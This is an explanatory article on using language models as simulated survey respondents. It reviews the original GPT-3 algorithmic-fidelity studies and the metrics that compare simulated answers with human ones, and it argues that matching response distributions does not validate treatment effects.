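# Algorithmic fidelity in language models: what it means, how it is measured, and why matching response distributions does not validate treatment effects

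## What are simulated survey respondents, and what can they be asked to reproduce?

A simulated survey respondent is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that a researcher has told to answer questions as a particular sort of person would, such as a retired teacher in Ohio or a 29-year-old Republican with a high-school education. Repeating this for a thousand or more such people, with characteristics taken from a real population or an existing survey, produces a silicon sample. Researchers hope that its answers resemble those the real people would have given. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree of resemblance, and much of the later work starts from their paper. In October 2026, Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, noted several startups and hundreds of research papers on the idea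 but doubted that it is a good one.

Much of the interest in simulated respondents comes from their low cost. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000, while the first of the three studies by Argyle and colleagues cost $29 in model fees. Academic researchers mostly consider simulations for pilot studies. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe using them to reveal that a task is confusing, get an indication of an effect's direction or help choose among designs before paying human participants. Companies use simulated respondents to test products and ideas. In autumn 2025 the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 simulated customers from the startup Simile to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think*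 (2026).

Political uses are more contentious. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about parties that test messages on simulated focus groups. Novelli sees little risk in doing this for internal brainstorming, but far too much in relying on it for a decision such as whether to enter an alliance. In March 2026, the news site Axios reported a poll finding that 88% of Americans regard maternal mortality as a serious problem. The polling site 50+1 pointed out that the respondents were software agents from a company called Aaru, and Axios had to add an editor's note, which Tangermann quotes in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*.

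### How a persona prompt changes the answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where xₙ is the next token and the tokens before it are the context. To produce a sentence, the software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. Argyle and colleagues show how the probabilities depend on context with two examples that differ by one word. A model might give "home" a much higher probability than "bananas" after "Can you come", but a much lower one after "Can you eat".

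The persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to simulate, uses the same dependence on a larger scale. Models learn from the writing of millions of different people, and strong Republicans write different things about the Democratic Party than strong Democrats do. A description of the person at the start of the context therefore shifts the probabilities of the answers that follow. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the background of a young, upper-class white man who was a strong Republican, and asked for four words that describe supporters of the Democratic Party. The model produced "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Given the background of an old, poor white woman who was a strong Democrat, the same model produced "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor".

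### From a survey record to a recorded answer

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) gives the full wording of one typical procedure. The report comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the outcome. The procedure starts from a June 2025 poll of 1,500 American adults. Each line of the data file holds one person's characteristics. Morris's example is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree and an income between $50,000 and $75,000, who is a moderate and an independent. A template turns the line into a persona prompt, which is a few sentences addressed to the model ("You are a 61-year old woman" and so on). The surrounding instructions tell the model to "act as a substitute for a human respondent", pick one of the listed answers and return it word for word.

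The researcher then asks the model a survey question. One question was whether policymakers should limit the ability of cities to pass zoning rules that keep out townhomes and apartments, or leave local rules as they are. Respondents could also say that they did not know. The researcher enters the model's answer in a new column of the file, next to the human answer, and moves on to the next line. After 1,500 rounds, the new column contains the silicon sample's answers to the question.

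Small choices in how answers are recorded can matter a good deal. Morris's prompt asks for the most likely answer given the persona. If 60% of the people who fit a description favour a policy, a model that has the right probabilities but always returns the most likely answer will put all of them in favour. Drawing answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, avoids this. In their study of voting, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3's probabilities directly instead of generating answers. They took the probabilities of the next words after "In 2016, I voted for", added up the variants that meant the same candidate ("trump", "donald", "republican"), rescaled the totals for the two candidates and counted anything above 0.5 for Trump as a Trump vote. PyMC Labs, working with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive on product tests, has the model reply in free text. Software then places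 the reply on a rating scale according to its similarity to a set of reference statements, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains.

A thin persona is built from eight or ten facts about a person, while a "digital twin" draws on much more, such as the person's earlier survey answers and the transcript of a long interview. Gallup is working with Simile to test agents of this kind, using in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter suggest that such agents might help to pre-test questions, but rule them out for Gallup's published population estimates.

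### Five targets

Whether a silicon sample succeeds depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, the zoning question could be part of an experiment, which Morris did not run, where some respondents first read a short message arguing that new apartments bring rents down. A researcher could then use a silicon sample to try to reproduce any of five targets, each more demanding than the last.

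The simplest target is the marginal distribution, or the share of respondents giving each answer to one question, in one population and under one condition. Among Morris's human respondents who saw no such message, 28% wanted to limit local zoning rules, 43% wanted to leave them unchanged and 29% did not know. The silicon sample, from OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model, gave 59%, 41% and 0%. The zero may be partly due to the instruction to return the most likely answer, since "don't know" is rarely anyone's most likely answer. Several measures summarize such a gap as a single number. A pollster who wants only the overall shares needs only this target.

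A subgroup distribution is the share of people giving each answer within a group, such as renters, Floridians or women over 60. The marginal distribution is the average of the subgroup distributions, weighted by group size, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half the population rents, and 40% of renters and 16% of homeowners want to limit the rules. The overall share is 28%. A simulation that swaps the two groups' shares also produces 28%, but wrongly shows more support among homeowners than renters.

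People's answers to different questions are also related, and social scientists often care more about these relations than about the share who give any one answer. Someone who wants more apartments in the suburbs may also worry about rent and distrust the city council. The share of people who hold each view doesn't determine how many hold both. If 28% want to limit zoning rules and 40% name rent as their main worry, anywhere from none to 28% of the population could hold both views. Testing whether a model reproduces these relations therefore requires several answers per person. Argyle and colleagues put a respondent's real answers to eleven questions into the prompt, asked GPT-3 for the twelfth, and compared the strength of the resulting associations with those in the human data.

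So far the targets describe opinion as it stands. A campaign that is choosing a message wants to know what the message would do, and for that some notation helps. For each person i, let Yᵢ(0) be the answer that the person would give without the message and Yᵢ(1) the answer after reading it, with 1 for wanting to limit the zoning rules and 0 for anything else. Statisticians call these two quantities potential outcomes; Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. The effect of the message on person i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of this difference over the whole population:

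ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

A conditional treatment effect is the average treatment effect (ATE) within a subgroup, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. If the message raises support by ten points among renters and has no effect on homeowners, and half the population rents, the ATE for the whole population is five points. This notation is valid only if one person's answer does not depend on whether somebody else read the message, and "reading the message" means the same thing for everyone.

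Nobody can both read the message and not read it, so one of each person's two outcomes is always missing. Comparing people who happen to have come across the message with people who have not can mislead, because the first group probably cares more about housing to begin with. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how badly such comparisons can go wrong with data on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a small puncture on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). The overall figures are misleading because large stones are harder to treat, and 77% of patients with large stones had surgery, against 24% of those with small stones.

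Random assignment removes this difficulty because a coin flip that decides who reads the message is unrelated to anyone's views, income or interest in housing. Before anyone reads it, the two groups differ only by chance. The average answer among people who read the message therefore estimates E[Y(1)] for everyone in the study, the average among the others estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference estimates the ATE. If support is 33% with the message and 28% without it, the estimated effect is five percentage points. The same subtraction among renters alone estimates their conditional effect, but with more noise because there are fewer people.

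A simulated experiment copies this design by putting the message into some prompts and leaving it out of others. It can also run the same persona through both conditions, which no human experiment can do. Recht says silicon samples are appealing because a perfect simulator of people would give a social scientist "perfect control over experimental conditions". A simulation can get the ATE right without getting the shares right. If it put support at 59% without the message and 64% with it, both shares would be about thirty points too high, but the estimated effect would still be five points.

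The spread of individual effects, meaning how the differences Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) vary from person to person, is the hardest thing to reproduce. An ATE of five points could mean that the message wins over 5% of people and puts nobody off or, in an extreme case, that it wins over 33% and drives away all of the 28% who were in favour before. A campaign would want to know which is true, but a randomised experiment with humans cannot distinguish them, because each person is observed in only one condition. Asking the same people before and after they read the message comes closer, but the first answer can influence the second. Morris compared each simulated answer with that of the real person behind the persona, but even a perfect score on that test would show only that the simulation reproduces Yᵢ(0).

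There is hardly any human benchmark for individual effects, and the simulated figures are hard to interpret. For example, suppose a message raises every persona's chance of favouring a policy from 28% to 33%. If the researcher draws one answer per persona independently in each condition, about 24% of the personas will appear to have switched to favouring the policy and 19% to have turned against it, even though the message shifted every persona's probability by the same five percentage points.

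## What does algorithmic fidelity mean, and what did the first study of it show?

Argyle and colleagues define algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the "patterns of relationships between ideas, attitudes, and socio-cultural contexts" in a language model match those in a range of human groups. Among Americans, for example, ideology is correlated with church attendance and vote choice, while church attendance is almost unrelated to whether a person discusses politics with family and friends. A model with high fidelity reproduces both the strong correlations and the near-absent ones, and does so for many different groups. The definition does not cover whether the model also gets the share of churchgoers right.

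Argyle and colleagues based the definition on an argument that GPT-3 contains many biases, which belong to different groups of people and point in different directions. Most discussions at the time treated bias as a single fault that runs through a whole model. When they asked GPT-3 for four words about Republicans, it produced "Conservative", "Male", "White (or Caucasian)" and "Christian" under the persona of a white man who was a strong Republican. Under the persona of an upper-class Hispanic man who was a strong Democrat, it produced "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". On this view, the model holds a separate distribution of answers for each kind of person, and the persona prompt selects one of them.

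Argyle and colleagues limited the claim to groups and did not expect to reproduce any particular individual's answers. They attributed the human-like answers to human-like associations between concepts within the model, but their tests could not support this because they compared only outputs.

### Four criteria and no threshold

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding whether a model has enough fidelity for social science. One is the Social Science Turing Test, which a model passes if readers cannot distinguish its answers from human ones. Another is backward continuity, which means that readers can infer the persona from an answer. For example, a reader who sees Republicans described as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic should be able to guess that the persona is a Democrat.

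Forward continuity means that an answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. "In 2016, I voted for" should be followed by a candidate's name, and a request for four words should get four words. GPT-3 did not always do this, and one simulated respondent gave more than twenty descriptions of Republicans. Finally, pattern correspondence requires the answers to show the same relations between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. If conservatives in a survey attend church more often than liberals, simulated conservatives should too, and by a similar margin.

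Only pattern correspondence tests the definition directly. Fluent and plausible text can pass the Turing test and show forward continuity while misrepresenting the relations. Stereotyped answers can even do better than real ones on backward continuity. If every simulated Democrat gave the most typically Democratic answer, readers would guess the party more easily than from the words of real Democrats, who often disagree with one another.

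"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical threshold for any of its criteria, because the right statistic depends on the data and the discipline. It calls instead for repeated support from several data sources, measures and groups, and treats a failure on any one criterion as a reason for lower confidence. This is reasonable for a new idea, but it means two researchers can disagree about whether the same result counts as a pass.

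### Taking the population from a survey

Even a model with perfect fidelity could misstate a country's opinions, because the people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of the country. Silicon sampling is the correction that Argyle and colleagues devised for this. Let V be a person's vote and B the person's backstory, meaning the characteristics in the persona prompt. The model's joint distribution of the two splits into two factors:

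P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P_model(B)

The factor P_model(B) reflects how often each kind of person figures in the model's training text, and this is the skewed part. If a researcher simply let the model talk, its overall distribution of votes would be the average over that skewed population:

P_model(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P_model(B), summed over all backstories B

Silicon sampling discards P_model(B) and takes the backstories from a representative survey instead. Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. The estimate becomes:

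P_silicon(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P_survey(B)

For example, suppose a model gives rural personas a 60% chance of voting Republican and urban personas a 30% chance, and that four fifths of its training text comes from urban writers. Without assigned personas, it would put the Republican share at 36%. If half of the electorate is rural, drawing the personas from a representative survey raises the estimate to 45%. Pollsters make a similar adjustment when they give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in their samples.

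The correction works only if P(V | B) is right. If 70% of real rural voters choose the Republican, the true share is 50%, and changing the mix of personas will not recover the missing five points. Argyle and colleagues acknowledged this, so they wanted evidence of fidelity before anyone relied on a silicon sample.

The correction also reaches only those characteristics that the prompt states. Let U stand for everything about a person that the backstory leaves out, such as age in a prompt that says only "rural". The model's answer for a backstory is itself an average:

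P(V | B) = Σ P(V | B, U) × P(U | B), summed over the unstated traits U

The distribution of traits that the backstory doesn't state, P(U | B), still comes from the training text. If rural people who write online are younger than rural people in general, survey backstories that omit age do not correct for the difference.

### Three studies of GPT-3

All three original studies used GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so their numbers do not describe current models.

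For the word lists, Argyle and colleagues started from a survey in which Americans wrote down four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. They built personas for 2,107 of these people from their ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and GPT-3 produced its own lists from the personas. The personas used coarse labels, such as "old" for anyone between 40 and 60 and "poor" for an income of $40,000. The researchers then paid 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, slightly more than half of which came from GPT-3.

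The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-3 therefore passed this Turing test, but each list had only four words, which gave the judges little evidence. The judges also guessed each writer's party from three options, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. They were right for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, so GPT-3's lists carried information about the persona, though measurably less than the human lists did. Judges found personality traits in 72.6% of human lists and 66.8% of GPT-3's, while GPT-3 mentioned social groups about eight percentage points more often.

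The voting study covered three presidential elections and used personas with up to ten characteristics, including party, ideology, race, age and church attendance. The researchers averaged the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the Republican candidate to estimate the Republican share of the vote. To compare individual votes, they converted each probability into a vote for one of the two main candidates, then calculated the tetrachoric correlation between these votes and the ones that the real people reported. This statistic assumes that each two-way choice reflects a position on an underlying scale, and estimates how closely the two scales agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

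| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation, all voters | Correlation, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The correlations for all voters are high, even for 2020, though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. Much of this success probably comes from party loyalty, which the prompt states. Among strong partisans, the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time in every election. When Argyle and colleagues removed parts of the backstory, GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, but did better with party.

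The method failed for pure independents, who lean towards neither party. In 2020 the simulated votes matched 53% of theirs, hardly better than a coin flip. The authors point out that such people are hard for anyone to predict, because they know less about politics, care less about it and feel torn between the parties. That is a fair defence of GPT-3, but the failure still matters to a campaign, which may be more interested in undecided voters than in loyal ones.

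The table also shows that the correlation can improve while the estimate of the Republican share gets worse. Between 2012 and 2020, the correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.94, but the error in the share grew from 1.3 points to 6.

The last study, a simulated interview, came closest to testing the definition. It used twelve questions about demographics, attitudes and behaviour from the 2016 survey. For each of 4,270 respondents, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict each answer from the person's real answers to the other eleven questions. After they dropped everyone with a missing or unusable answer, 1,782 people remained.

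They measured the association between each pair of answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when knowing one answer says nothing about the other, to 1:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

Here n is the number of people, r and c are the numbers of possible answers to the two questions, and χ² measures how far the table of paired answers differs from what we would expect if the answers were unrelated. The researchers calculated V once from the human answers alone and once with GPT-3's answer replacing the human answer to one of the questions. The two values differed by 0.026 on average, which the researchers called "a stunning correspondence".

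That average understates the errors because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Individual gaps ranged from −0.241 to 0.168. The V between interest in politics and talking about politics was 0.40 among the humans, but 0.16 when GPT-3 predicted who talks about politics. For ideology and church attendance, V fell from 0.28 to 0.07. For talking about politics and church attendance, it rose from 0.01 to 0.18.

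The pairs that involve age make the match look even better. With 1,782 people spread over about seventy ages, V would be around 0.2 by chance even if age were unrelated to the other answer, and nearly all the human and simulated values for age are close to that. Without those pairs, the gaps listed in the paper's appendix average about 0.06 in absolute value, while the human associations average about 0.15. GPT-3 reproduced the pattern only roughly, though it did tend to produce strong associations where the human ones were strong, as with party and vote (0.37 against 0.48).

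GPT-3 produced each simulated answer from the same person's eleven real answers to the other questions, and each comparison paired simulated answers with real ones. The study therefore resembles filling in a gap in a nearly complete questionnaire more than replacing a survey. Argyle and colleagues repeated the calculation using GPT-3's answers on both sides of each pair and found a similar pattern with more noise, but each simulated answer still depended on that person's real answers to the other questions.

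### Relations, shares and effects

The interview study's data show that a model can reproduce the relations between variables and still be far off on the share of people who give each answer. Among the simulated voters, 52% chose somebody other than Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, compared with 8% of the real ones. Of GPT-3's simulated respondents, 97% were white, 76% were male and 0.2% had a graduate degree, compared with true figures of 80%, 48% and 20%. When the researchers changed a setting so that GPT-3 almost always returned its most likely answer, it identified every respondent as white. The voting study could not have revealed the surplus of third-party votes, because it counted only words that referred to the two main candidates or their parties and rescaled the result.

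A model can therefore do tolerably well on the relationships in the definition and very badly on the marginal distributions that pollsters publish. It can also match those distributions but get the relationships wrong, as when errors in different groups cancel. Yet many later researchers use "algorithmic fidelity" to mean that the answers themselves match. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the extent to which a model's outputs reflect the beliefs and attitudes of the group it simulates, leaving out the relationships between those beliefs.

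The change suited Amirova and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare interviews. They had GPT-3.5 simulate a counterpart for each patient in a study where people with heart failure talked about what helps or prevents physical activity. The main themes were strikingly similar, but the differences in the interviews' structure and tone were even more striking. The simulated patients also gave more accurate answers than real people tend to, which the paper calls a hyper-accuracy distortion. Amirova and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 did not have enough fidelity for this question, and that researchers should assess fidelity anew for each question and population.

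*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* goes further by measuring fidelity as a distance between distributions. It compares how 193 people and five language models rated 50 social groups, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount by which one set of ratings would have to shift to become the other. This distance is easy to calculate and to compare across groups, and it can show that a model serves some groups worse than others. But it describes one set of ratings at a time and doesn't measure how a person's ratings relate to their other views.

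The original studies did not test experimental effects. Their data concern Y(0), the answers that people give in an ordinary survey, and no simulated respondent read a message that others did not. Checking P(V | B) without a message gives little evidence of how much a message would change that distribution.

Pattern correspondence concerns relations between variables, but it doesn't show whether a model predicts treatment effects correctly. Churchgoers voted for Trump more often than others did, but we can't infer from this whether starting to go to church would change a person's vote. A model could reproduce every association in a survey and still be wrong about what changes people's minds.

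*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) separates the question of how closely simulated answers resemble a population's from the question of whether they help researchers anticipate a treatment's effect. It notes that later work found simulations misrepresenting statistical relationships as well as the shares of people giving each answer. It also notes that a human convenience sample, such as volunteers recruited online, can differ from the population and still yield a similar treatment effect. So close resemblance is not required for accurate treatment effects, nor does it guarantee them.

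### What the same group has recommended

Argyle and colleagues mostly recommended using silicon samples before a human study, to try out question wordings, sort through possible measures, look for relations that deserve attention and plan the analysis. A researcher who noticed an interesting relation in the simulated data could then design a study to find out whether it was causal. Argyle and colleagues also wrote, more boldly, that models could be useful "prior to or in the absence of human data", which leaves open the option of skipping the human study.

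For either use, researchers must first establish fidelity for the model and topic at hand, which requires human data. The savings therefore come from questions that people have not yet been asked, and the method depends on fidelity carrying over to those questions from the ones used to test it. The group's later work gives reasons to doubt that it does.

Some of the doubt concerns the model, because the GPT-3 of the original studies had undergone little alignment, the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested six openly available models, each with and without this training. In one exercise, each prompt gave the model a persona who liked, disliked or was neutral towards a group, then asked for an opinion of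 that group. A third of the personas disliked the group. About a third of the unaligned models' answers were negative, compared with about 9% of the aligned models' answers.

Lyman and colleagues also repeated the word-list study, leaving out one model that could not do the task, and found that alignment had mixed effects. It brought the models closer to the human lists in how often they mentioned social groups, but further away in how extreme the lists were. The human respondents used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats, and alignment reduced this difference in the models' lists. Lyman and colleagues note that people worried about political bias may welcome this change, but that it makes the model less representative of what people think. They also restate pattern correspondence as a requirement that answers show the full range of expected variation. A model could meet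 that requirement and still get the relations between answers wrong, so the group's own criterion has moved some way from the definition of algorithmic fidelity.

The other doubt concerns the task the model is used for. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must say what they want to infer before they can say whether a model has succeeded. That could be an average, the variance of the answers, the views of a small group, or the relation between a stimulus and an outcome. Argyle and colleagues think "it is unlikely that success on one will imply success on the others". They describe their own original paper as an attempt to reproduce averages and the relations between demographics and attitudes. They list separately the relation between a stimulus and an outcome, which is what an experiment measures.

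Argyle and colleagues advise researchers to validate the model in every study that uses one. Researchers can do this before they publicly register their plans, or they can register in advance the standard the model must meet. Each study would then have its own threshold, which partly makes up for the lack of one in the original paper. Argyle and colleagues also warn against reading too much into failures, because a failure may be due to a poor prompt or the wrong choice of model, whereas a single success shows that a model can do the task.

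The group has since turned to experiments. The Social Science and AI Lab at Brigham Young University, whose members include several of the original paper's authors, lists *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs* among its works in progress. The paper is about how researchers can obtain causal rather than observational estimates from a language model. The earlier zoning example shows why the two might differ. A model told that a persona has read an article in favour of new apartments could answer as a person would after reading it, or as the sort of person who reads such articles would have answered anyway. Only the first kind of answer shows the article's effect. The paper sets out a research design to distinguish the two kinds of estimate and applies it to one published political science study. The lab's summary does not report the results.

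## How is the match between simulated and human answers measured?

Argyle and colleagues judged GPT-3 mostly by measures of association, such as Cramér's V between pairs of answers. Later studies usually just measure how far the simulated share for each answer is from the human share. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reviews 27 studies that compare simulated answers with human ones. Of these, 23 looked at marginal distributions and only five at the relations between answers.

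Much of this work still uses much the same method as *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), although the nine models tested in that paper are long out of date. The paper introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 American groups such as Democrats and people over 65.

### From a survey to a score

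The researcher first chooses a human survey. Public surveys like Pew's are convenient, but their results may be in a model's training text, which would inflate its score. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by including answers about the 2025 German federal election, which were probably not in its models' training text.

Studies also differ in how their persona prompts describe people. OpinionQA's prompts describe only a group, for example by telling the model to pretend to be a Democrat. Ahnert and colleagues write a prompt for every respondent, as Morris did, then average the answers within each group. If the prompts state each person's party, a close match on a political question is weak evidence that answers will match as well when the researcher knows only age and region. Hou and Wang add that a persona built from a long interview may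 already contain the answer, so the model only has to retrieve it.

The simulated shares can come straight from the model's token probabilities, as in the GPT-3 voting study. OpinionQA lists the options as A, B, C and so on, takes the log-probability ℓₖ that the model assigns to each letter as the next token, ignores all other tokens and rescales:

qₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ), summed over all options j

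Here qₖ is the simulated share for option k. Researchers can instead have the model answer many times and count the answers, or ask it for the shares directly. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tell the model to divide 1,000 hypothetical people among the options. They report that token probabilities are unavailable for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and through Anthropic's interface, so OpinionQA's method no longer works on some major commercial models.

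Collecting more simulated answers reduces noise but doesn't correct errors in the model's probabilities. In an example by Hou and Wang, 45% of people choose an option, while the model chooses it 50% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval around the simulated share contains the true 45% in 81% of cases with 100 simulated answers, but in only 11% with 1,000.

Before comparing the shares, the researcher applies the survey's weights. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the human share for option k is

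pₖ = Σ wᵢ × 1[yᵢ = k], summed over all respondents i

where yᵢ is person i's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is k and 0 otherwise. Simulated respondents who copy people in the survey need the same weights.

Hou and Wang show how a wrong mix of personas can hide errors. Suppose two groups each make up half of the population, and 30% of the first and 70% of the second support a policy, so overall support is 50%. The model overestimates support by ten points in both groups, at 40% and 80%. If 70% of the silicon sample comes from the first group, the model's overall estimate is 52%, only two points too high. Correcting the mix raises the estimate to 60%.

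### Six measures and one example

Suppose that 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% of people choose answers 1 to 5 on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a silicon sample, the shares are 0, 20, 60, 20 and 0%, so no simulated respondent strongly agrees or disagrees.

The difference in means is the easiest comparison:

Δ = Σ k × qₖ − Σ k × pₖ = 3 − 3 = 0

The simulation gets a perfect score on this measure. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) use a version that divides the gap by the human mean in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, and it would also give an error of 0%. The mean also depends on how the researcher numbers the answers. In one of their questions, people compare their standard of living with their parents', and "not sure" is coded as 6, one step beyond "much worse". A simulation with too few "not sure" answers and too many pessimistic ones could therefore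 still match the human mean.

The variance ratio compares the spread of the answers, with μ for the mean of each distribution:

VR = Σ (k − μ_q)² × qₖ / Σ (k − μ_p)² × pₖ = 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33

A ratio below 1 indicates variance compression, which means the simulated answers vary less than the human ones. But the ratio does not measure where on the scale the answers fall. If 80% of people strongly agree and 20% strongly disagree, a simulation with those percentages reversed still has a ratio of 1.

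Total variation distance adds up the gaps between the shares and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.20

Total variation distance is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. It ignores the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everybody answers with "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" would both have a distance of 1 from the human answers.

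Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when the simulation gives no weight to an answer that some people chose, as happens here at both ends of the scale. Comparing each distribution with their average, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) / 2, avoids this:

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ) = 0.11

The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some researchers report its square root, which is 0.34 here, so the same word can refer to different numbers in different papers. This measure also ignores the order of the options, and it can't be explained as plainly as "one in five people would have to change their answer".

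The same simulation can also look better under one measure than under another. In the example, 1 − JSD is 0.89, while 1 − TV is 0.80. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulates surveys of security specialists, reports a larger discrepancy. The models' answers looked close to the humans' under Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most models were far off under a score based on the chi-square distance.

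Wasserstein distance takes order into account. It is the smallest total movement, in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. With Pₖ and Qₖ for the shares of people and of simulated respondents who chose k or lower:

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over k = 1 to 4, = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4

The calculation corresponds to moving the 10% at each end two steps to the middle. OpinionQA turns this distance into an alignment score by dividing it by the largest possible value, subtracting the result from 1 and averaging over questions:

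Alignment = average of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. The example scores 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90, which is high even though the simulation has lost two thirds of the variance. Wasserstein distance also assumes that the steps between adjacent options are all equal. Answers like "refused" have no natural position on that scale, and OpinionQA compares them separately.

All of these measures compare crowds. When each simulated respondent copies a real person, the researcher can also calculate the individual-level mean absolute error, the average gap between person i's answer yᵢ and the simulated answer ŷᵢ:

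MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

The shares in the example do not determine this number. It is 0.4 if the simulated answers are assigned to the people they match best, and 0.96 if they are unrelated to the people they are supposed to copy. The measure also doesn't capture how well the distributions match. A model that answers 3 for everyone has an error of 0.8, lower than the 1.2 of a model that reproduces the human shares exactly but assigns the answers at random, although a pollster would much prefer the second model.

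### A floor and a baseline

Two groups of people from the same population never give exactly the same shares, so zero is the wrong standard for a distance. The right standard is the distance between two human samples of the same size. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula for the total variation distance that a perfect simulator would show, on average, against a sample of n people:

E[TV] ≈ ½ × √(2 / (πn)) × Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

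The simulator here has the true shares, so all of the distance comes from the luck of the human draw. Between two independent samples of n people, the expected distance is √2 times as large. For the human shares in the five-point example, the formula gives:

| People in each sample | Perfect simulator against one sample | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
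| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A distance of 0.20 is therefore about six times the human-to-human floor in a survey of 1,000 people, but barely above the floor in a group of 30. Groups of about 30 are common in this research. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that a single wave of a large American panel contains about 30 Black Republicans.

They also measured the floor directly by splitting the respondents in a group into two random halves and comparing them. The results were within 2% of the formula's predictions. (Each half has only half the people, so the distance between halves is twice what a perfect simulator would show against the whole group.) Ignoring the floor can produce false findings. In the raw data, models seemed worst at simulating groups with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists. These groups are also small, and subtracting the expected noise removed the disadvantage.

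A floor shows how good a simulation could be, but researchers also need a baseline without a language model to judge whether the simulation was worth running. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. A model that predicts 60% of individual answers correctly is a large improvement over a table that predicts 40%, but worse than one that predicts 65%.

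In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used both kinds of reference to interpret scores from a study of Lithuanian employees. The best of 37 language models reached 0.81 on their combined score, which has a maximum of 1. The real answers of the 100 people the models were simulating scored 0.89, and a conventional statistical model fitted to data from other employees scored 0.82.

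For yes-or-no questions, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) instead converts a model's fidelity into an equivalent number of human respondents. Someone budgeting a survey can use this number more easily than a distance of 0.11.

### Choices that move the score

A model's score also depends on how the questions are asked, including details unrelated to opinion, such as the order of the answer options. Hou and Wang describe work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on questions from the American Community Survey. When the researchers shuffled the options, many models' answers moved towards equal shares for every option, so part of what had looked like an opinion was apparently a preference for a letter or a position.

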